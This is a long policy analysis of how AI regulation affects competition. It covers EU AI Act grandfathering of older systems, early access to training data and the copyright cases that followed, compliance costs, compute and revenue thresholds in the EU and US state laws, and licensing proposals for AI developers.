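| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | After a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | After a significant change in design |

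High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. Some large EU databases have until the end of 2030. The Act's bans on certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation, apply to both old and new systems.

The exemption for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, is modest. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and they have further duties for models above a compute threshold. They had to meet these requirements immediately for a model released in September 2025, but had two more years for one released in July. Because the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, the rules for old and new models differed in practice for only one year.

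Two years is also about as long as a leading model lasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. The exemption therefore ends after roughly one product's commercial life, which is close to what Revesz and Lienke wanted for power plants.

A successor model can inherit an older model's extra time, which ends in August 2027. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and an upgrade, Opus 4.1, on 5 August, three days after the cut-off. The upgrade would share the older model's extra time only if both used the same pre-trained base.

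### High-risk systems have no end date

The exemption for private high-risk systems looks more like the one in the Clean Air Act. It has no end date, and the Omnibus enlarged it. The cut-off had been 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. Because the technical standards were late, the EU postponed both the main duties and the cut-off, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by two years for regulated products. Every system that reaches the market before the new cut-off can qualify.

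Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company that has lawfully supplied a single unit before the cut-off can go on selling others of the same "type and model" without certification. Suppose one company sells its first CV-screening program in November 2027 and a rival sells a similar one in January 2028. The rival must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and assess its product against the law. The first company has none of these duties, even when it sells the same program to new customers after the cut-off.

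An exemption is a bigger privilege for software than for a power plant. An exempt boiler can run for at most 8,760 hours a year, so customers who want more electricity must eventually get it from a regulated one. Software has no such limit, so an exempt program could in principle supply the whole market.

The condition that ends the exemption is fairly strict, however. Any significant change to a system's design triggers all the duties, including the assessment. A recital in the original Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that affects compliance and that the provider had not planned for in the first assessment. An exempt system never had a first assessment, so it is harder to say which later changes count. Companies and regulators could easily argue over this for years, as utilities and the American government did over maintenance.

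How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on how a system is built. A company that runs its hiring tool on another developer's language model will have to switch when that model is retired, perhaps within two years, and replacing the tool's main component would probably count as a significant change. A bank that scores borrowers with its own small statistical model could leave it unchanged for much longer. The exemption may last longest for simple, ageing systems and discourage their owners from improving them. A company that finds its program ranking women unfairly low might hesitate to redesign it thoroughly, although discrimination law would still apply.

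Some customers will limit the advantage. Public authorities need compliant systems by August 2030, and a cautious bank or hospital may insist on certification sooner. A company that sells to both kinds of buyer would probably find it simpler to make one compliant product. The exemption does not pass to a redesigned successor, so it creates no chain like the one for medical devices. Still, a fixed end date for private systems, like the one for public authorities, would remove most of the remaining risk with little downside.

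### Early access to training data

Early developers may also have an advantage that no legislature chose to give them, because they collected text from the web when few site owners objected. To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI gathered millions of pages, without paying for them, by following links that users had posted on the forum Reddit. By 2024 Google was paying Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its content.

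Website owners have also blocked the programs that collect text. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited C4, a large public collection of web text. By April 2024, owners had restricted about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions had appeared within a year, and developers that copied the pages before they were restricted still have the text.

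Copyright law is the same for early and late developers, so it does not grandfather anyone in the strict sense, but failing to enforce it against early copying can have a similar effect. American copyright owners generally have three years to sue, although many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. The EU comes closer to a formal exemption, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not require developers of models released before August 2025 to retrain them or remove data where that is impossible or would be disproportionately hard.

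But courts have made some early developers pay. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A newcomer can now buy and scan the books instead. If each second-hand copy cost $15 and scanning it another $15, the same library would cost about $14 million, around a hundredth of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

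Other rulings leave the price of data unclear. In another case that June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but he thought other authors with better evidence might often win. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, which its models could reproduce. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected most of what remained of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, partly because Stability's model did not store copies of the pictures. The music start-ups Udio and Suno settled with major record companies that autumn and agreed to license the companies' songs. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over about 20,000 songs.

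Competition depends partly on when developers have to pay for their data. Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, when it was a small company. By the time it settled, investors valued it at $183 billion, and the payment was less than 1 per cent of that. Thomson Reuters, which owned the dominant legal database, sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used AI for legal research, in 2020 for training on its editorial notes. Ross closed within a year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and in February 2025 a judge ruled that it had infringed copyright. An early developer that survives long enough can pay for its data with money that the data helped it earn or raise, while a newcomer that wants a licence usually has to pay before it has any customers. Reddit's $60 million a year is more than a quarter of the $225 million that a final training run of 10^26 operations might cost,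 but only about 0.6 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

Newcomers have ways around this. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been archiving the web since 2008 and lets anyone download its snapshots, so much of the text that sites now block is still available, though copyright may apply to it. A newcomer can also build on an open-weight model whose developer has already trained on the early web, and so share that developer's advantage, much as a new medical device shares the status of an old one. The blocks and fees are harder to avoid for recent news, new forum posts and other material that nobody collected in time.

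## Compliance costs and compute thresholds

A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run a safety programme that costs $20 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on the programme, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. If each would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit, the programme would take 40 per cent of the smaller company's profit and 1 per cent of the larger one's.

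A fixed compliance cost also sets a minimum size for staying in business. If F is the yearly cost and m is the share of revenue that a company would otherwise keep as profit, the company breaks even at a revenue of

R = F / m

If F is $20 million and m is 10 per cent, R is $200 million. A smaller developer needs investors who will cover its losses until it grows past that point.

### Data protection rules for companies of every size

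The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, took effect in May 2018. It relaxes some record-keeping rules for organisations with fewer than 250 staff but otherwise applies to a two-person start-up much as it does to Google. The largest fine is 4 per cent of annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, so a small company could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue.

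Websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and an index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, largely because vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

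A website could be liable for what its vendors did with personal data, which gave it a reason to keep the ones it trusted most. A small vendor could therefore lose customers even after paying to comply, so fixed costs may not be the main reason for the effect. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. If websites went back to their old vendors because they no longer expected fines, strict enforcement would have made the effect last longer.

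The losses among new products look worse. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Few people can tell in advance which app will become popular, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. Using a model of users' choices and developers' decisions to launch apps, they estimated that the GDPR reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

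That estimate depends on comparing the store before and after the law. The GDPR covered any app with European users, which left few unaffected apps for comparison, and Google introduced new technical requirements in August 2018. Many apps are also hobby projects, whose makers will give up over legal paperwork that would not stop a company about to spend $225 million on a training run.

Some of the GDPR's costs grow with the amount of data a firm uses. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than similar American firms and did 15 per cent less processing, as if data had become 20 per cent more expensive. Because firms pay this kind of cost on every unit of data, it does not favour large firms as a fixed cost does.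 The study covers only firms that were already using the cloud, so it leaves out any that the law stopped from starting.

The GDPR probably reduced entry, at least where products are cheap to make. That is much weaker evidence about an industry where a product costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

### Starting with the largest firms

A legislature can exempt small companies by setting a threshold. This works in the opposite direction to grandfathering, because the largest firms, which are often the oldest, have to comply first. If the $20 million programme applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a new company would avoid a bill that could have ruined it. The exemption would do little to help it compete with a $20 billion rival, for which the programme is a trivial expense.

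The drawback of a threshold is that growing past it is expensive. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found 416 firms with exactly 49 employees in one year's records and only 160 with 50.

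They used a model of how firms choose their size to estimate that the laws would have to cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour to explain this pattern. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of French GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely enough to prevent the laws from causing unemployment. However, social security records show less clustering below 50 employees than the tax records used in the study, which suggests that some firms may have under-reported their staff rather than stayed small.

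A revenue threshold for AI developers would create the same temptation to stay below it. If the threshold is $500 million and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $100 million in sales to cover a $20 million compliance bill, so it would make more profit just under $500 million than at $580 million. But a company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, and few investors would want it to stop growing to avoid a safety report. Developers that grow slowly are more likely to cluster below the threshold.

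### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act uses only a compute threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning its failures or misuse could harm the public on a large scale. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, though the official code of practice allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways.

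Three American states use a higher compute threshold and reserve the heaviest duties for developers above a revenue threshold. New York originally planned to cover models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's. It made revenue the test of a large developer and cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois copied these definitions in July.

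| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | No fixed number of days | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
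| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

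Illinois is the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be able to see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The audit fee cannot depend on the result.

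A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has much less to do. When it releases a new model, it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions, all of which could fit on one page. It must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines in the table for the three states apply only to large developers.

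Most AI start-ups fall outside these rules because they build products on models that other companies trained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law excludes them. The rules are less clear for a company that retrains someone else's open-weight model. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by how much computing the developer itself has used, which seems to exclude a company that makes modest changes to another's model. The Illinois definition is less explicit. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

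OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably be among the companies with the heaviest duties in Illinois, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that this covers every major frontier developer in the world.

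The EU's threshold affects more companies, including some fairly small ones. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models from 12 developers that were trained with more than 10^25 operations. One of those developers was the French start-up Mistral, whose revenue was then far below $500 million.

The revenue test also produces odd results. It counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates from all sources, so a supermarket chain that trained its first frontier model would immediately count as a large developer. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. With no revenue, it would have only the light duties, however powerful its models were.

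### What compliance costs a developer

Public estimates of the cost are rough. The best-known official figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which covered a different part of the AI Act. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk product, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those sums could hurt a start-up with annual sales of €2 million from hiring software, and the rules for high-risk products have no compute threshold that would exempt it.

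Testing a frontier model costs much more than managing paperwork. The invented figure of $20 million a year would pay for 30 specialists at $500,000 each and leave $5 million for audits and outside tests. That is probably generous for what the state laws now require. The final training runs in this comparison use the rental price from the earlier example:

| Developer's spending | Amount | $20 million as a share |
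|---|---|---|
| One final training run of 10^25 operations | $22.5 million | 89 per cent |
| One final training run of 10^26 operations | $225 million | 9 per cent |
| OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 | $5 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | Almost $40 billion a year | 0.05 per cent |

The extra cost to the leaders is lower still, because they were already doing much of this work. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before the law required them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also suggests that the three states' rules are similar enough for a developer to combine its compliance work. Combining it helps a company with $600 million in revenue more than one with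 $20 billion, because three separate programmes would burden the smaller company more.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering their laws, but neither statute specifies whether the shares depend on revenue. If five developers split a $5 million budget equally, each pays $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. Shares based on revenue would avoid this disparity. The maximum fines have the same flaw, because $1 million deters the bigger company much less.

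### A fixed line and growing training runs

If a developer's largest training run uses C operations and grows by a factor of g each year, the developer reaches a compute threshold L after

t = ln(L / C) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. An entrant that trains at 10^24 operations and quadruples its runs every year crosses the EU's threshold in about 1.7 years and the American one in 3.3.

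The entrant may be no closer to the frontier by then. If the leader starts at 10^27 operations and grows at the same rate, it will be at 10^29 when the entrant reaches 10^26, still a thousand times ahead.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year. The ranges are wide because they depend on how fast investment grows and how developers divide their computing among models. Even the low figure for the EU threshold is more than three times the number of models Epoch AI had counted above it in mid-2025.

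The cost of a training run that reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations is also falling. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that it would drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If compliance costs stay the same, they would become five times as large relative to the cost of the training run that triggers them. New York's original $100 million condition would have prevented this, because $100 million buys more computing as prices fall.

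More efficient training also makes it easier to stay below compute thresholds. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it halves five times in 3.3 years, so a developer could then match an old model that took 10^26 operations with only about 3 × 10^24 and stay below every threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly that amount to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models in late 2024.

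More efficient training therefore helps an entrant that only wants to match an earlier leading model. Entrants competing at the frontier will use the savings to train something better and exceed the compute threshold anyway. Efficiency gains also mean that the law stops covering some models as capable as the ones legislators were worried about when they wrote it.

One alternative is a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. An entrant using a thousandth of the leader's computing would never be covered. But a developer would have to know how much computing its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. A rising threshold could also exempt dangerous models. If 10^26 operations are enough to produce a model that can help someone make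 a biological weapon, that model is still dangerous after the leaders reach 10^29.

### Who can move the line

The EU can move its threshold most easily. The AI Act requires the European Commission to update it as technology changes, and the new threshold takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

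In the American states, officials can only recommend a new number, and the legislature has to pass it:

| State | Who reviews the law | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | January 2027 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency | January 2029 |

New York's office can also write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the thresholds are in the statute.

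California gives its reviewers the clearest instructions. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold that depends on rivals' secret training runs would do badly on all three criteria. The reviewers must also try to limit the definition of a large developer to "well-resourced" companies, which gives entrants some protection against gradually coming under it.

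A recommendation is easy to ignore, however. Zach Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums attributed the persistence of old laws mainly to inattention, and a number in a legal definition is easy to forget. The developers that most need a higher threshold will be small and new, with few lobbyists. A threshold that rose automatically each year unless the legislature stopped it would not depend on their lobbying.

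### Regulating companies instead of models

Another answer is to regulate the company that makes a model instead of counting the model's operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the most advanced AI. Its sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current year.

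One criticism of compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by using more compute on each question after training. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A developer can also run hundreds of small models as a team, which may be more dangerous than any one of them.

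Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point or let a model keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these count as training and warn that states could give different answers. The European Commission's guidelines include the computing used to generate artificial training data, while the three state laws list the original training run and later modifications but do not mention such data. A developer near the threshold could have an incentive to move work into a category that does not count, much as French firms seem to have under-reported their staff.

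A rule for companies would also cover risks that do not come from a single model, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. Such a rule would avoid disputes over whether an upgrade is a new model, because a company could report every few months on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems.

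These are good arguments for basing the duties on the company. The state laws already largely do this, with frameworks that cover security, internal use and management. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step.

Their claim that a company threshold will need updating less often is weaker if the threshold is based on spending. If an entrant spends $50 million on research and development and its spending grows 3.5-fold a year, like the cost of training leading models, it passes $1 billion in about 2.4 years. The entrant in the earlier example takes longer than that to reach 10^26 operations. However, a company that crosses a spending threshold can afford to comply. The $20 million programme is 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget, but almost nine-tenths of the cost of a final run at the EU's threshold.

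Revenue moves more slowly than either. The state laws do not adjust the $500 million figure for inflation, but after a decade of 3 per cent inflation it would still be worth about $372 million in today's money. A revenue threshold can miss a company like Safe Superintelligence, which can spend billions before it sells anything. Spending is a better measure for that case, and it includes experiments as well as final training runs. But a regulator would have to decide which research counts as general-purpose AI, and a private company can classify its expenses in many ways.

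Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might divide its research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and they expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with only five to ten frontier firms in the United States. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the limit. Exempting entrants assumes that they are not yet dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal would not be enough if such abilities spread. They admit that they have no very good answer to this objection.

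### Do thresholds protect entrants or trap them?

Thresholds protect entrants from compliance costs, and experience with the GDPR suggests that this is worthwhile. In California, an entrant with $100 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to publish a short report, whereas a $20 million compliance programme would have cost it a fifth of its revenue. But this protection does little to help companies reach the frontier. Current state rules would rarely have stopped a company that can pay for a 10^26-operation training run, and an exemption does not help a company that cannot.

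Customers can also undo some of the protection that thresholds give small developers. After the GDPR, website owners favoured vendors they trusted, and a hospital or bank could do the same with AI by asking every supplier for an independent safety audit. Large developers will have one from 2028 because Illinois requires it. A small developer would have to buy one or risk losing the contract, even though the law would not require it.

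The risk that compute thresholds will catch new entrants is greater in Europe. An entrant that trains a model with 10^24 operations can cross 10^25 within two years, and it then faces the full duties even if it has hardly any revenue. Simplified compliance may keep the cost down, and the Commission can raise the threshold. If the Commission does neither well, a rule that first applied to the industry's richest companies will apply to dozens of much poorer developers.

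In the American states, the same entrant crosses the compute threshold in about 3.3 years but has only the light duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so the entrant usually has some time to prepare. The threshold is therefore unlikely to trap entrants while the duties stay as they are.

The duties attached to a threshold may grow. Illinois took California's definitions less than a year after California adopted them and added a yearly audit. Legislators can easily add requirements to an existing threshold without reconsidering whether the number suits the heavier burden. A threshold that is harmless when it requires developers to publish a report would be much more serious if it required them to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

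## Licensing and approval before release

A developer that must publish a safety report can release its model as soon as it has written the report, but one that needs a licence has to wait for an official, who may refuse. That risk can matter more to a newcomer than the cost of the paperwork.

### From registration to capped licences

Rules about entering a market differ in how much power they give someone else to stop a newcomer:

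| Rule | What a newcomer must do | What can keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority what it is releasing | Very little |
| Reporting | Disclose risks and accidents | The cost of the work |
| Audit | Pay an independent checker | The cost, or a shortage of auditors |
| Licensing | Wait for an authority to approve the company or its product | A refusal or a long delay |
| Capped licences | Obtain one of a fixed number of licences | Other firms already holding them all |

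A company can estimate what registration, reports and audits will cost and decide whether it can afford them. With licensing, it may spend the money and get nothing. Suppose a start-up spends $225 million on a training run and expects the model to earn $300 million after other costs. If p is the chance of approval, the run is worth the money on average only if

p × 300 > 225

so the start-up needs a better than 75 per cent chance. An incumbent with income from older models can survive a refusal and try again, while the start-up may not. An authority could reduce this risk by settling the tests before training begins.

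An audit becomes a licence if the law forbids release without a clean result, because the auditor can then block the release. If the number of licences is capped, even a company with a safe product may have to stay out or buy a licence from an incumbent, as new taxi owners in New York had to do with medallions.

### Entry rules in 85 countries

Even ordinary paperwork can be a serious obstacle. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official steps needed to start a small company in the largest city of each of 85 countries in 1999. Canada required two steps, taking two days and costing $280, while Italy required 16, taking at least 62 business days and costing $3,946. The average country required about ten steps, 47 business days and fees equal to 47 per cent of a year's income per person. These figures assume that officials caused no delays and took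 no bribes.

Djankov and colleagues found that countries with stricter rules for starting a company had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products or less pollution. Better products or less pollution would be expected if governments screened new companies to protect the public. Countries with more democratic and limited governments had lighter rules, even after accounting for income.

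Comparing countries cannot show that the rules caused the corruption. A country with weak courts may check companies in advance because it cannot punish them later. The study also left out rules for particular industries, including environmental ones, so it is weak evidence about tests of whether a product is dangerous. Djankov and colleagues concluded that entry rules mainly benefit the officials who administer them, which is a different problem from incumbents using rules to keep rivals out.

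One of their examples does show how delay can favour richer applicants. In Georgia, an entrepreneur could complete 13 steps in 69 business days for $375, or pay a legal advisory firm $610 to finish everything in three days.

### Hospitals and licensed occupations

In roughly two-thirds of American states, a hospital needs a "certificate of need" before it can add certain beds, equipment or services. Legislators wanted to stop hospitals from buying expensive equipment that would stand idle, so the state considers whether the area needs the addition. But in many states, existing hospitals can oppose a rival's application by arguing that the market is already full.

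Thomas Stratmann and Jacob Russ estimated in 2014 that states with certificate-of-need laws had 99 fewer hospital beds per 100,000 people, compared with a national average of 362. States differ in many other ways, and one aim of the laws was to limit the number of beds, so the estimate does not show how much the laws harmed patients.

Pennsylvania offers a better test because it ended its programme in 1996. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found in 2010 that the number of hospitals offering heart bypass surgery rose by more than 40 per cent after the repeal. More patients went to better surgeons, but the cost of setting up the new surgery units roughly cancelled out the benefit. The law had clearly kept hospitals out, but the public lost less from it than one would expect from the number of hospitals excluded.

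Occupational licensing also reduces entry. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared workers on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence. They found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent on average.

When a state begins to license an occupation, it often lets people already doing the job continue without meeting the new requirements. Suyoun Han and Morris Kleiner (2021) studied these exemptions using 75 years of data on 13 occupations that every state licenses. Workers, including exempt ones, earned more the longer a licensing law had been in force. Han and Kleiner suggest that an established occupation gains political influence, which makes it easier to raise the requirements for newcomers.

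Occupations that were already doing well may have won licensing laws sooner, which could explain some of the link. But if Han and Kleiner are right, an exemption can become more valuable after the law passes, because each new requirement applies only to later entrants. An AI developer might also keep its exemption indefinitely, unlike a worker, who eventually retires.

### First with a new medical device

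Medical devices are an important case in which going first was a disadvantage. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) uses FDA approvals between 1977 and 2007 to compare how long the first and second companies with each new type of device spent in the approval process. The first company spent 34 per cent longer, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the second.

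The delay used up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

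The first company to apply waited longer because nobody had settled what evidence the FDA needed. The company did not know which data to collect, and the agency did not know how to judge the results. Stern found that the novelty of the technology itself was largely unrelated to approval times. When the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. The first company had helped work out the requirements at its own expense, and its competitors could then use them.

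Earlier studies found the opposite for drugs, where the regulatory process favoured early entrants. Stern points out in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* that drugs are more uniform than devices and have been regulated for decades. A company with a new drug therefore has a better idea of what the FDA will ask for.

The burden on device pioneers also discouraged small companies from going first. The share of companies with limited access to money was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers. The study covers only approved devices, so it misses companies that gave up or never applied. A pioneer that waits longer still usually reaches the market before its rivals, so the delay shortens its lead but does not necessarily remove it.

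*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) examines what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Innovation increased in the affected types, especially among small companies and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase. Clear standards may help newcomers, but removing unnecessary requirements can help them more.

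For AI, these findings suggest that today's leading developers might bear much of the burden of a new approval system. For example, the first developer to seek approval for a model that can design proteins might spend months working with the regulator to develop a test of whether it can also help design a weapon. Later applicants could use the same test if the regulator published it.

But a pioneer can also be a newcomer. Suppose a regulator designs its tests for models whose weights stay fixed after release, and a start-up then builds one that keeps learning from its users. The start-up is the pioneer, but it is an established company's next chatbot that goes through a familiar process. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs, and an approval test written around current models could do that.

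### What the American proposals require

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. This change suggests that incumbents may not always want licensing. A leading company benefits if a licence requirement keeps competitors out, but it loses sales if its own models have to wait for approval.

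In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal released a one-page outline of a licensing system for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, replaced the licence with compulsory testing. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days and would impose fines of at least $1 million a day on companies that did not comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers would have to take part before releasing a covered model but would not have to pass. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

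Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a different bill on 21 July 2026 (AIP, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass another, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House the same day.

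In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have championed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would license some auditors instead of developers. The proposals differ in whom they cover and when:

| Proposal | Who must take part | What the review covers | Time limit | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's outline, 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or high-risk AI | Risk management and testing before release | None | Not addressed |
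| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Dangerous behaviour, including loss of control | None for finishing a test | No clear exemption |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, July 2026 | Providers of models with dangerous abilities, whatever the company's size | Security threats, including hacking and weapons design | Access at least 21 days before release | Access rule applies to new releases |
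| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | One year after the law passes, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later | Framework must cover them |

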